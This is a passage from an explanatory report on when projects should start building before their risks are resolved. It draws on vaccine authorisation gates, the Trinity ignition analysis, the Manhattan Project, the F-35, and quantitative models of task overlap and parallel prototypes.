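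The officials expected to lose some of the money. A profile of Slaoui on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website said hundreds of millions of doses might be thrown away if the trials failed. One supplier, Emergent, signed contracts worth $261 million to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, according to BloombergQuint's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine*. That vaccine and three of the other five still had no US authorisation when GAO published its report in February 2021. The $13 billion is therefore the amount the government stood to lose, because it was too early to count its actual losses.

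Early manufacturing also produced less than its planners had hoped. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged an order of magnitude too high. Factories were short of capacity and trained staff, and one waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to be ready to ship within a week. These problems limited production even though manufacturing had started before the trial results were in.

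### What authorisation still required

The main gate came before stored doses could be given to the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can authorise a product in an emergency on less evidence than it needs for a full licence. But a vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, so FDA officials wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial showing that it was safe and effective. BioPharma Dive reported that the vaccine had to be at least 50% effective.

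The FDA also required companies to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*). The guidance called for researchers to monitor well over 3,000 vaccinated people for serious side effects, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*. The agency also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, which gives some evidence of whether a vaccine prevents serious illness (Alabama Public Radio, 2020).

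Two months of follow-up was a compromise. An application for a full licence typically includes at least six months, although most side effects appear within six weeks or so. Some of the FDA's outside advisers worried that two months was too short, and they broadly agreed that the agency should not accept less than its guidance required, according to slides from the FDA (2020). People were dying while the companies waited, which was an argument for a shorter period, but doses were scarce at first, so earlier authorisation would have protected fewer people than the daily death toll suggests. A vaccine that the public distrusted would have protected fewer still, and the FDA's advisers had heard that the speed of development was making people hesitant.

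The FDA also kept the gate even though its two-month requirement made authorisation before the presidential election in November unlikely. The agency published its guidance in October 2020 amid reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Two administration officials denied this to reporters. In December the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, both about 95% effective in their trials.

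Even a well-placed gate cannot detect every problem. In the first weeks of vaccination, health officials found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, a trial would have to give about 90,000 doses to produce one case on average. The FDA warned people with relevant allergies and kept the trials running, so testing continued after authorisation.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

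Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists had to consider a harm for which no H would be large enough. The explosion might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused. If that fusion released enough energy to fuse nuclei in the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Edward Teller raised the danger of runaway fusion at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller had reportedly done calculations that suggested it was possible, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe estimated that the probability was very low. That summer Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. The two men wanted further experiments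 to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen, according to Compton's memoir, as cited in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

The project's physicists settled the question by calculation instead. Hot air loses energy by radiation, so a fusion reaction can spread only if it supplies energy faster than the air radiates it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the highest rate that theory allowed. They also assumed that only the reaction that releases the most energy would occur. Hawkins and colleagues report that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. At three million electron volts, or about 35 billion degrees, the losses were 60 times the gains. That temperature was more than 100 times what the physicists expected in a fission bomb.

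The project accepted this margin. The air would have to be far hotter than the bomb could make it, and even then the reaction would die out. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious and say that, without measurements, nobody could call it impossible. On the fusion rate, Hawkins and colleagues have the better argument, because the calculation already assumed the worst value and a measurement could only have made the result more reassuring. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, that measurement had little value because it could hardly have changed the decision.

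However, a worst-case number does not account for a process that nobody has thought of. The fullest surviving analysis is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They found that energy losses always exceeded gains, though by less at very high temperatures. Reaching those temperatures would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They still left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and they recommended further work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found them lower than those used in the report.

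Compton later gave a very different account of the safety margin. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) quotes a published interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for such a figure, because the 1946 report contains no probability. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was much too large.

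Compton's number is useful mainly as evidence of what a senior official thought acceptable. More than two billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of at least 6,000 lives, not counting anyone born later. Saunders says a risk of one in 1,000 would probably have been too high for Trinity, which still leaves a wide range of risks that might have been acceptable.

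Kent found similar confusion half a century later, when physicists assessed whether a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it could not. But in an early draft, one group said a bound on the risk of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. Kent argues that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He wants people to agree on such limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to include experts who have no stake in it, whereas at Trinity the people building the bomb checked the danger themselves.

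### Sorting each step by what it commits

The vaccine makers and the Los Alamos physicists could work quickly for most of the project because the gravest danger came in a late step. Managers can find such a step by dividing the plan finely enough that making something and exposing people to it are separate steps. They can then ask, for each step, what could not be recovered if the project stopped the next day.

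| Step | What it commits | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Making vaccine doses during the trials | Money | Compare the time saved with the possible write-off |
| Choosing the dosing schedule for phase 3 | Future options | Ask what a delay or a second version would teach |
| Starting phase 3 before phase 1 ends | Volunteers' safety | Require early safety data and consent |
| Vaccinating the public | Other people's safety | Require the full evidence, whatever the schedule |
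| Detonating the first bomb | Other people's safety | Rule out the catastrophe first |

If the step commits only money, the managers can apply the rule with q set to zero and accept that they will sometimes lose. They should still check that the project can survive the loss, since a step that makes money on average can still bankrupt the company.

Steps that rule out later options are easier to miss, because the loss appears later. Pfizer and Moderna tested a two-dose schedule for their Covid-19 vaccines in phase 3. When supplies ran short, giving twice as many people a single dose might have been attractive, but almost everyone in the trials had received both doses, and the FDA said it could not draw conclusions about one. Testing a single dose as well would have made the trials larger or slower, so the companies may have chosen correctly. Managers should weigh the money and time needed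 to keep an alternative open against the chance that they will want it, and start early only if the time they save is worth more than the option they lose.

If a step puts other people's safety at risk, it needs a gate, and managers should write down the evidence required to pass it before they see any results. In deciding, they should consider the harm from delay if it would fall on the same people the gate protects, as it did in the pandemic, but not the company's own lost revenue.

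A step that at first risks only money can also come to influence the later decision. Stockpiling doses commits only money, but a government that has paid for hundreds of millions of them has a reason to want them approved. As a project spends more before a gate, failing there costs more, which strengthens the case for giving the decision to someone who did not spend the money. Operation Warp Speed, for example, paid for the doses, but the FDA decided whether anyone could use them.

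## Choosing how much of the work to overlap

A company that can safely start some work early still has to decide how early. The battery company's line team could start six months before the cell team finishes, one month before, or on the same day the cell team starts. The best choice depends on how soon the cell's design settles, how much a late change would cost the line team, and whether the company wants the cheapest battery or one ready by a certain date.

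### How fast information settles and what a change costs

*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) introduced the two main concepts in research on overlap, evolution and sensitivity. Evolution is how quickly the earlier task's information approaches its final form. It is fast if most of the values settle early, and slow if they keep changing until the task ends. Sensitivity is how much work the later team must redo when the information changes.

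Sensitivity can differ greatly from one value to the next. Lin's *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* describes a mobile phone casing with two slots whose positions depend on four dimensions. Changing any one dimension alters a quarter of the design, but three of the dimensions each spoil only one slot in the mould when changed, while the fourth spoils both. For the whole phone, Lin used a sensitivity of 1.6, meaning that changing 10% of the design spoils 16% of the mould work done so far.

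Krishnan and colleagues match each combination of evolution and sensitivity with a kind of overlap.

| Earlier task's information | Changes to the later task | Kind of overlap | What the teams do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles fast | Cheap | Distributive | Freeze some values early and start from estimates of the rest |
| Settles slowly | Cheap | Iterative | Start from estimates and update the work as they change |
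| Settles fast | Costly | Preemptive | Freeze the values ahead of schedule, then start |
| Settles slowly | Costly | Divisive | Split the information and start only on the settled parts |

They applied the framework to electronic pagers and car doors, and a made-up example of each shows how it works. Suppose a pager's engineers are still rearranging its circuit while a colleague writes the program that will test it. Each change takes the programmer an hour to handle, so the programmer can start at once and revise. Now suppose stylists are still reshaping the outside of a car door while toolmakers wait to cut the steel dies that will press it. Recutting steel is expensive and the surface will change until late, so the toolmakers should not cut yet. But if the door's overall size has been fixed for months, they can already order the steel.

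Freezing a value early shifts the burden to the earlier team, which gives up any improvement it would have found later. The more the value is still changing, the more that team loses. If the tasks are coupled, the managers have to judge evolution and sensitivity in both directions, since either team may have to wait for the other.

The later team also has to use early information differently. *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) gives the example of a kitchen planner who works from an architect's preliminary floor plans and will probably have to plan the kitchen twice. The planner expects the usual floor plans six months sooner, but parts of an early plan are guesses. If the architect marked which walls might still move, the planner would avoid much of the second attempt.

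### Weighing the time saved against rework and meetings

Rework caused by using preliminary information can take up to half of a firm's engineering capacity, according to Terwiesch and colleagues. Loch and Terwiesch (1998), in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering*, worked out how long an overlap should last if the only aim is to finish as early as possible. In their model, the later team gains time by starting early but loses some of it to rework. Meetings reduce the rework because the later team spends less time building on outdated information, but they also take time. The best overlap is shorter if the earlier team changes its design more often or if each change affects more of the later team's work.

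A simpler calculation, with invented numbers for the battery company, shows why. Suppose the cell team makes two changes a month on average, and each one spoils a tenth of what the line team has built. Work done one month before the cell is finished then has an 82% chance of surviving, and work done six months before has a 30% chance. Suppose also that answering the line team's questions delays the cell by 0.3 months for every month of overlap.

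| Months of overlap | Months of line work that survive | Delay to the cell | Net months saved | Net months saved with twice as many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Six months is the best overlap in this example. The earliest work has a 30% chance of surviving, which just pays for the 0.3 months of delay that each month of overlap causes. Write k for the number of changes per month multiplied by the share of the work that each one spoils, and c for the delay per month of overlap. The best overlap is then

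x = ln(1/c) / k.

Doubling k halves the best overlap to three months. With twice as many changes, a line team that overlapped with the cell team for twelve months would finish about a month later than one that waited.

If communication took no time or money, starting the next stage earlier would always make the project finish sooner, though sometimes only slightly. Lin cites Roemer and colleagues' proof of this "overlapping rule", and found that engineers at a phone company followed it. The company designed its phones in Shanghai, and a supplier more than 1,000 kilometres away in Shenzhen made the moulds. The engineers usually asked the supplier to begin as soon as it had any information.

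Lin simulated one of the company's projects and found that this could make it finish later. If the two firms needed less than 15 days to sort out changes affecting the whole mould, the supplier should start at once. If they needed 25 days, it should wait until day 16. In the simulation, the designers discover their errors when the prototype is ready on day 12, so a supplier that expects slow coordination does best to start soon after that. Lin took the inputs from interviews about a single project, so the exact days mean little for other firms. But slow coordination is common when two companies share a project, and managers who overlap work because they are in a hurry may not have allowed for it.

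Loch and Terwiesch also found that the best meeting frequency rises and falls with the rate of design changes, so teams whose designs are settling can meet less and less often. Faster settling may make the best overlap longer or shorter. It makes an early start less likely to meet late changes, but it also means that a team can get most of the information it needs after a short wait. Managers have to choose the overlap and the meeting frequency together, because setting a long overlap first and then cutting meetings to save time will cause both rework and delays.

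### When the same people must do both tasks

In the battery example, each task has its own team. *Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline*, by Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues, considers a project in which two coupled tasks share one group of engineers, who must stop at a deadline. The engineers aim to make the best product they can by then, measured by a score such as a chip's speed or the number of bugs removed from a program. Progress on one task lowers the other's score by a rework fraction, as in the work transformation matrix.

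Call the tasks A and B, and suppose the engineers provide one unit of labour per period. If all of them work on A, then A gains a points and B loses R_A × a, so the product as a whole gains a(1 − R_A). If all of them work on B, the product gains b(1 − R_B). If they divide their time, with a share φ on A, each unit of labour produces a′ on A or b′ on B. The product then gains

φa′(1 − R_A) + (1 − φ)b′(1 − R_B).

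Suppose they spend S_A periods on A alone, S_B periods on B alone, and the rest of the T periods on both. The final score is

P = a(1 − R_A)S_A + [φa′(1 − R_A) + (1 − φ)b′(1 − R_B)](T − S_A − S_B) + b(1 − R_B)S_B.

Neither task may finish with a score below zero, which stops the engineers from spending the whole project on whichever task earns points faster.

In an example project with ten periods, the engineers divide their time evenly when they work on both tasks, A and B. Each task gains one point per period when they work on it alone, and both rework fractions are 0.3. If they do A first and then B, the product gains 0.7 points in every period and finishes with 7.0. Any division of the time between the two tasks gives the same result, provided each gets at least 2.3 periods.

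If the engineers work on both tasks throughout, the score is

10 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7) × joint rate = 7 × joint rate,

where the joint rate is what one unit of labour produces when the two tasks run side by side. A joint rate of 1.3 gives 9.1, and a joint rate of 0.8 gives 5.6. Working together is therefore better only if it makes the engineers more productive, for example because the people on A can answer B's questions at once. Strong coupling is not enough, because in this example the rework fractions reduce both plans by the same 30%.

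Joglekar and colleagues contradict this result in part of their advice to managers. They say that a sequence is best if each task gains more when the engineers work only on that task. With a joint rate of 1.3, A gains 1 point per period when it has all the engineers, but only 0.455 when it has half of them and B is creating rework for it. The same is true of B, so this advice favours a sequence. But it leaves out the loss on the other task, which is 0.3 points per period while the engineers work on A alone. The product therefore gains only 0.70 points per period from a sequence, compared with 0.91 from joint work, when both tasks gain. Joglekar and colleagues reach the correct conclusion elsewhere in the same article, where they compare the effects on the whole product.

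The mistake could matter in practice. Joglekar and colleagues illustrate their method with a software company they call Softex, where more than 25 developers were connecting a website to older systems. Both teams said joint work slowed their own progress, so the researchers recommended working in sequence. They would have consulted the system's architect about the whole product only if the teams had disagreed. The recommendation may still have been right, because the software's structure kept the coupling weak. But a team that has to share its engineers would report slower progress even if each engineer were getting more done, so the managers should have asked how much each person achieved.

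The model also assumes a fixed amount of labour. If the project can hire a second group of equal size, each task can have a full group for all ten periods. Joint work then scores 14 times the joint rate, which is better than 7.0 whenever the joint rate is above 0.5, though it costs twice as much in wages. Overlap could save the camera's viewfinder and body teams so much time because they did not have to share staff. Managers who plan to overlap two tasks should check that they have enough people for both, because otherwise they only split the same labour between the tasks.

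### Overlap when uncertainty is high

Joglekar's engineers know their rates in advance, as did the managers in the battery calculation. Bhuiyan, Gerwin and Thomson (2004), in *Simulation of the New Product Development Process for Performance Improvement*, examined how overlap performs when teams have good information and when they don't. They built a computer simulation with a company's help and checked it against a published account of five case studies. They varied the amount of overlap and how much departments worked together, and measured the development time and the effort in person-days.

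Bhuiyan's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Models of Concurrent Engineering Processes and Performance* (2001), describes a simulation of the same kind. Activities either run in sequence or overlap by 33% or 66%. The amount of time that engineers and people from other departments, such as manufacturing, give from the start of the project also varies. The simulation includes rework and learning, and chance affects how often a team has to repeat its work. Bhuiyan set up four conditions by combining different levels of evolution and sensitivity. Uncertainty is low if people can get the information they need and high if that information is incomplete.

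Bhuiyan, Gerwin and Thomson found that, when departments cooperated to some extent, more overlap helped if uncertainty was low and did harm if it was high. Overlap without any cooperation, which they call an "early start in the dark", did worse than "over-the-wall" development, in which each department finishes its work and passes it on without consulting anyone. In the thesis, Bhuiyan had ranked over-the-wall development last, but had also found that overlap without cooperation made performance worse.

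For uncertain projects, they advise running the stages in sequence but involving the later departments from the start. For example, the battery company's production engineers would attend the cell team's reviews and could warn that a shape was hard to manufacture, but they would not order any machines. Beyond some point, more cooperation takes extra effort for each month it saves. A team dedicated to one project is worth its cost when uncertainty is high, but not when it is low.

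Evidence from real projects supports the part about cooperation. *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design* reports a survey of 120 healthcare and telecommunications projects in which firms redesigned a business process while developing the software for it. The survey found less rework on both the process and the software when the two sides planned together. All the projects were concurrent, however, so the survey cannot show whether doing the work in sequence would have been better.

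In the simulation, incomplete information is the reason to wait, which seriously undermines the usual argument that teams should build early because so much is unknown. Loch and Terwiesch reached a similar result by a different method, finding that the best overlap gets shorter as uncertainty rises.

But in the simulated projects, an earlier team could finish its work without anything from the later one, which is not possible in some real projects. If a risk appears only in the assembled system, more time on the earlier stage will not reveal it. Bhuiyan's thesis gives this view some support. In a mathematical model of decisions within a team, concurrent work was more valuable than sequential work when one person's actions strongly affected another's. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, which Bhuiyan turned to because the mathematics needed too many simplifying assumptions. Uncertain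 projects should therefore avoid overlap unless their managers can name a risk that only building would reveal.

### Trying several designs at once

RAND's advice on parallel approaches seems to point the other way, since it was meant for teams that know too little to choose a design. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the case for parallel work was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Lenfle describes a plan in which the team drops the weaker designs as its estimates improve.

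*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reproduces a numerical example that Nelson gave in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design also works in the end, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and complete one of the best.

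With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore

10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ,

and the expected time in months is

40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Chance of finishing by month 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 40% |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 64% |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 78% |
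| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 87% |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 92% |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 40% |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it often spares the Air Force the cost of completing a poor design. A third saves a further 4.3 months, a fourth 2.6 and a fifth 1.6. Nelson assumed that a month's delay cost $1 million, which makes three the best number. A fourth is worthwhile only if a month's delay costs more than about $2.2 million, and a fifth only above about $4.8 million. This example fits RAND's finding that the gains fall off after three or four approaches.

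But the number is not a general rule. Scherer calculated the best number of experiments for a firm when each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success would bring in $25,000 a year. If the firm had to run them all at once, it should run 108, and there would still be a one in three chance that all of them failed. The best number falls again when trials are expensive. If each fighter prototype cost $30 million instead of $10 million, even the second would be worth building only if a month's delay cost more than $2.5 million.

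Scherer objects that Nelson left out the cheapest plan, trying the designs in turn. The Air Force builds one prototype, completes it if it is good, and otherwise starts another. With up to three attempts, this plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the plans that build prototypes at once, but it takes almost 66 months. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months, or roughly $540,000 for each month saved. Trying designs in turn becomes even more attractive if the engineers learn something about the next design from a failure.

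Scherer also found that, in the example with many unlikely experiments, splitting them into two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first round made the second unnecessary. A third or fourth round added little. Using two rounds raised the expected development time from 1.0 to 1.42 years, so a firm whose opportunity will soon close might still prefer a single round.

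### Least effort or success by a date

Bhuiyan and Nelson give advice about different practices, so they disagree less than they seem to. Overlap does harm under uncertainty when one team builds on another's unfinished results. Rival prototype teams do not use each other's results, so a change to one aircraft creates no rework on the others. The battery company could follow both by developing three cells at once and building the production line only after it has chosen one.

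The best amount of overlap also depends heavily on the project's goal, even when the technology and the amount of uncertainty are the same. If the Air Force wants to spend as little as possible, it should build prototypes one at a time. If it needs the fighter by month 40, that plan has only a 40% chance of success, while building three prototypes at once has a 78% chance.

A deadline can also justify some overlap, even when overlap would make the project later on average. Suppose the battery company has to finish by month 20. If it runs its stages in sequence, it will finish at month 24 and miss the deadline. If it overlaps them by six months, it has a 25% chance of guessing correctly and finishing at month 18, and a 75% chance of making a serious mistake and finishing at month 27. The average finish is then almost 25 months, and the expected amount of work is higher as well. But a 25% chance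 of meeting the deadline may be worth the extra work and later average finish, because working in sequence is certain to miss it. If the deadline were month 25 instead, the company should work in sequence, because it would be certain to finish in time.

This argument applies only if the company has a realistic chance of finishing in time. An overlap that would take 22 months even with a perfect guess would waste money in the same way as the sequence. The argument also does not apply if the company set the date itself, or if a wrong guess could injure its customers.

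### An order for the choices

Managers can start with cheap tests that might rule out a design. If no design is a clear favourite and delay is expensive, they can then begin work on several, usually three or four if each has a fair chance. Work that any of the designs would need can also start early. A change of chemistry would have little effect on the factory site or its power supply, so the battery company could prepare both while the cell teams are still competing, but it should hold off on the machines that fill and seal the cells.

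Lenfle reports that Christoph Loch and his colleagues advise dropping the weaker approaches early, while they are still cheap, and reusing what the losing teams learned. Once one design remains, the managers can decide what to freeze. They should look for values that would cause the later team a lot of rework if changed, and that the earlier team can settle without losing much. A cell's outer dimensions may qualify, because the line's machines must grip the cell and the cell team can still improve the chemistry inside. For values that cannot be frozen yet, the cell team can give the line team a range and say when it will narrow. Somebody should also have the authority to refuse late changes to frozen values, or the line team will soon stop relying on them.

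The teams next choose how often to exchange results. They can base this on how many changes they expect, perhaps exchanging results daily while a prototype is under test and weekly when the design is changing little. A change to a value that the other team is about to use should not wait for a meeting. If the teams cannot exchange results that quickly, because they work for different firms or have no time to spare, the managers should shorten the overlap.

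The managers need a record of rework to know when to stop. Each month the line team can note how many changes arrived and how much finished work each one spoiled, then recalculate the chance that new work will survive. Suppose the team started six months before the cell was due, expecting two changes a month, but receives four. By the earlier formula the best overlap is now three months, so the team should stop building and resume when the cell is three months from completion. Meanwhile, its engineers can help the cell team settle the design. If the managers agree on this threshold before work begins, they will find it easier to stop when the line team already has machines on the factory floor.

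## What happened when large projects built before the risks were resolved

The Manhattan Project is the best-known project that started building before it had resolved its risks and still succeeded. The F-35 fighter is the usual example of a project where building early went badly. These cases show how building early can help or hurt a project, but not how often it works, because people cite them for how they turned out. Studies of larger groups of projects find less dramatic results.

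### How the Manhattan Project committed itself

In 1942 physicists knew of two materials that might power an atomic bomb. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and it is hard to separate because the rest is almost identical to it. Plutonium is easy to separate from uranium by chemistry, but only a nuclear reactor could make enough of it, and the first reactor did not run until that December.

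In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken over the Manhattan Project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so if they said 100 pounds of plutonium, the true amount could be from ten to 1,000 pounds. Lenfle quotes Groves's memoirs, in which the general compares himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and 1,000 guests.

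A gated project would have waited for a better estimate of how much plutonium to produce. But physicists could not study plutonium properly with only microscopic amounts of it, and nobody could make much more without building a reactor. The bomb's designers therefore needed some of the plant's plutonium before they could tell the plant's designers how much to produce.

By November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production. Groves wrote that they would proceed even if they had to rely on "the most meager laboratory data". The chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, while it was still developing the components and scientists were still studying the process. DuPont's engineers also built a smaller pilot plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and ran it while they worked on the main one.

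The leaders also pursued several approaches in parallel. By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, wrote that five of them looked equally promising, and that dropping any might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders soon narrowed the five to two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion.

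The Los Alamos laboratory worked on several bomb designs at once. Its first choice was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 neither separation method was enriching uranium enough for a bomb. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. The neutrons released would start the chain reaction before the gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle.

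Physicists repeated the measurements until July and then accepted that a plutonium gun would not work. This left the project with too little enriched uranium for the gun design and no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion. Because the measurements were new and might be wrong, he arranged the shutdown of work on the plutonium gun so that the teams could resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month's work.

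Oppenheimer had suggested in June that the uranium separation methods could be combined. The project had passed over a third method, thermal diffusion, but the Navy had continued to develop it. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but it would still help if the other plants started with that slightly enriched uranium. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

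By April 1945 it was clear that the best arrangement was to enrich uranium first by thermal diffusion, then by gaseous diffusion, and finally by electromagnetic separation. The three methods had begun as rivals but were now stages of a single process. Lenfle points out that this was possible because the plants all produced uranium, differing only in how enriched it was, so one plant could feed another without any redesign. Two rival engines for the same aircraft could not be combined in this way.

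Oppenheimer's laboratory froze the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. In August the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

### What saved the project

Because DuPont built reactors while Los Alamos was still designing the bomb, the laboratory discovered the flaw in the plutonium gun with a year left to fix it. If DuPont had waited for a finished bomb design, Los Alamos would have had no reactor plutonium to measure, and its engineers would have kept refining a gun that could not work. But the small reactor at Oak Ridge produced enough plutonium to reveal the problem. Building the full-scale plants at Hanford at the same time saved years but gave the bomb's designers much less information.

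The project could respond because it had pursued different approaches in parallel. If Los Alamos had studied only the gun, it would have had to start work on implosion in July 1944. Instead, it already had a group with more than a year's experience of implosion, and the mathematician John von Neumann had made important suggestions the previous autumn. But the original plan, to pursue competing approaches and choose the best, had failed by then. Lenfle credits the recovery to adding a method, combining methods and moving staff between them, none of which was part of that plan.

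President Roosevelt's support gave the Manhattan Project almost unlimited resources. According to Lenfle, Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another merely promising, the project should build both. The leaders therefore didn't have to choose between methods, and they could pay for plants that might prove useless. They could not have bought the knowledge that reactor plutonium behaved differently, or a team that already understood implosion.

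A project with an ordinary budget cannot copy Hanford, but it can copy the small reactor and the small backup team. These were among the cheaper parts of the plan and did much to save it, but they did not guarantee success. In 1944 some scientists doubted that implosion was possible at all, and if they had been right, the money spent on the plutonium works would have been wasted.

### When the reason for hurrying disappeared

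The United States hurried because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late November 1944, scientists on the Allied intelligence mission Alsos read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was far from having one. Germany surrendered the following May, two months before the first test.

The project did not slow down. Lenfle describes growing pressure, from February 1945 onward, to settle the designs and prepare for the attacks on Japan. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but he was an exception.

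Once Germany was no longer a rival, h, the monthly risk of losing the opportunity in the rule for starting early, would have fallen almost to zero. The war against Japan set a different kind of deadline, because each month of fighting killed more people but no rival was about to finish first. Ending the war sooner may have been a good reason to continue at full speed, but it was a new reason and called for a new decision. The government had already paid for most of the plants, so stopping would have saved comparatively little money, while the remaining step was irreversible and would kill people outside the project.

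Managers who use a deadline to justify overlap should therefore write down the fact the deadline depends on, such as a rival's progress, and assign someone to check whether it is still true. Otherwise a project can keep the same pace out of habit after the reason for the deadline is gone.

### The F-35 and other weapons bought before testing ended

Lockheed Martin began producing the F-35, a stealth fighter for the United States and its allies, when flight testing had barely started. The Department of Defense completed the original development programme in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over the planned cost, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). By then Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 aircraft.

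In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to put the F-35 into production so early "acquisition malpractice". He said the programme's managers had trusted their computer models so much that they did not expect flight tests to find serious problems. In other words, they thought they had already resolved risks that only the assembled aircraft could reveal.

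The $250 billion is not the price of overlap, since a programme of that size has many reasons to cost more than planned. The cost that comes directly from overlap is the cost of retrofits, which are changes to units the factory has already built. If a factory builds r aircraft a month, tests reveal a fault after m months, and the repair costs c per aircraft, the retrofits cost

r × m × c.

If a project builds four aircraft a month and takes 30 months to find a fault, it has 120 aircraft to repair. At $2 million each, the repairs cost $240 million. At one aircraft a month, they would cost $60 million. A project that must start production early can therefore limit the cost of repairs by building slowly until tests stop finding faults.

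A 1987 act of Congress put a gate in the middle of production. A major weapon could not go beyond "low-rate" production until it had completed its initial operational testing, in which the armed forces try it under realistic conditions. But the F-35 was officially still in low-rate production in March 2024, after about 1,000 had been built, so the limit provided little protection.

Other programmes have repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. GAO reports that the Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before finishing the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them, and it is still reviewing the other two. The Army acquired nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and is putting them into storage. In April 2026 the Air Force approved production of the T-7 training jet, although most of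 its development testing will run until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

Some of the reasons officials accept such risks are sound. *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the Navy, drew on interviews with people who ran or oversaw weapon programmes. The interviewees said that an urgent military need could be worth the extra cost, and that a shipyard with no work loses skilled people it may not get back. They also pointed out that waiting can add risk. If a supplier stops making a part while an aircraft is still in testing, the engineers have to replace it with something less proven.

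Other reasons were mistakes. Some managers did not notice that one task depended on another, and others assumed that a part arriving a week late would delay the product by only a week. But if a shipyard can deliver only when the water is free of ice, a few days' delay in the autumn can become two or three months. Birchler and colleagues cite a 1998 survey of about 300 risk analysts, in which 44% of the risk ranges in cost estimates were intuitive judgements.

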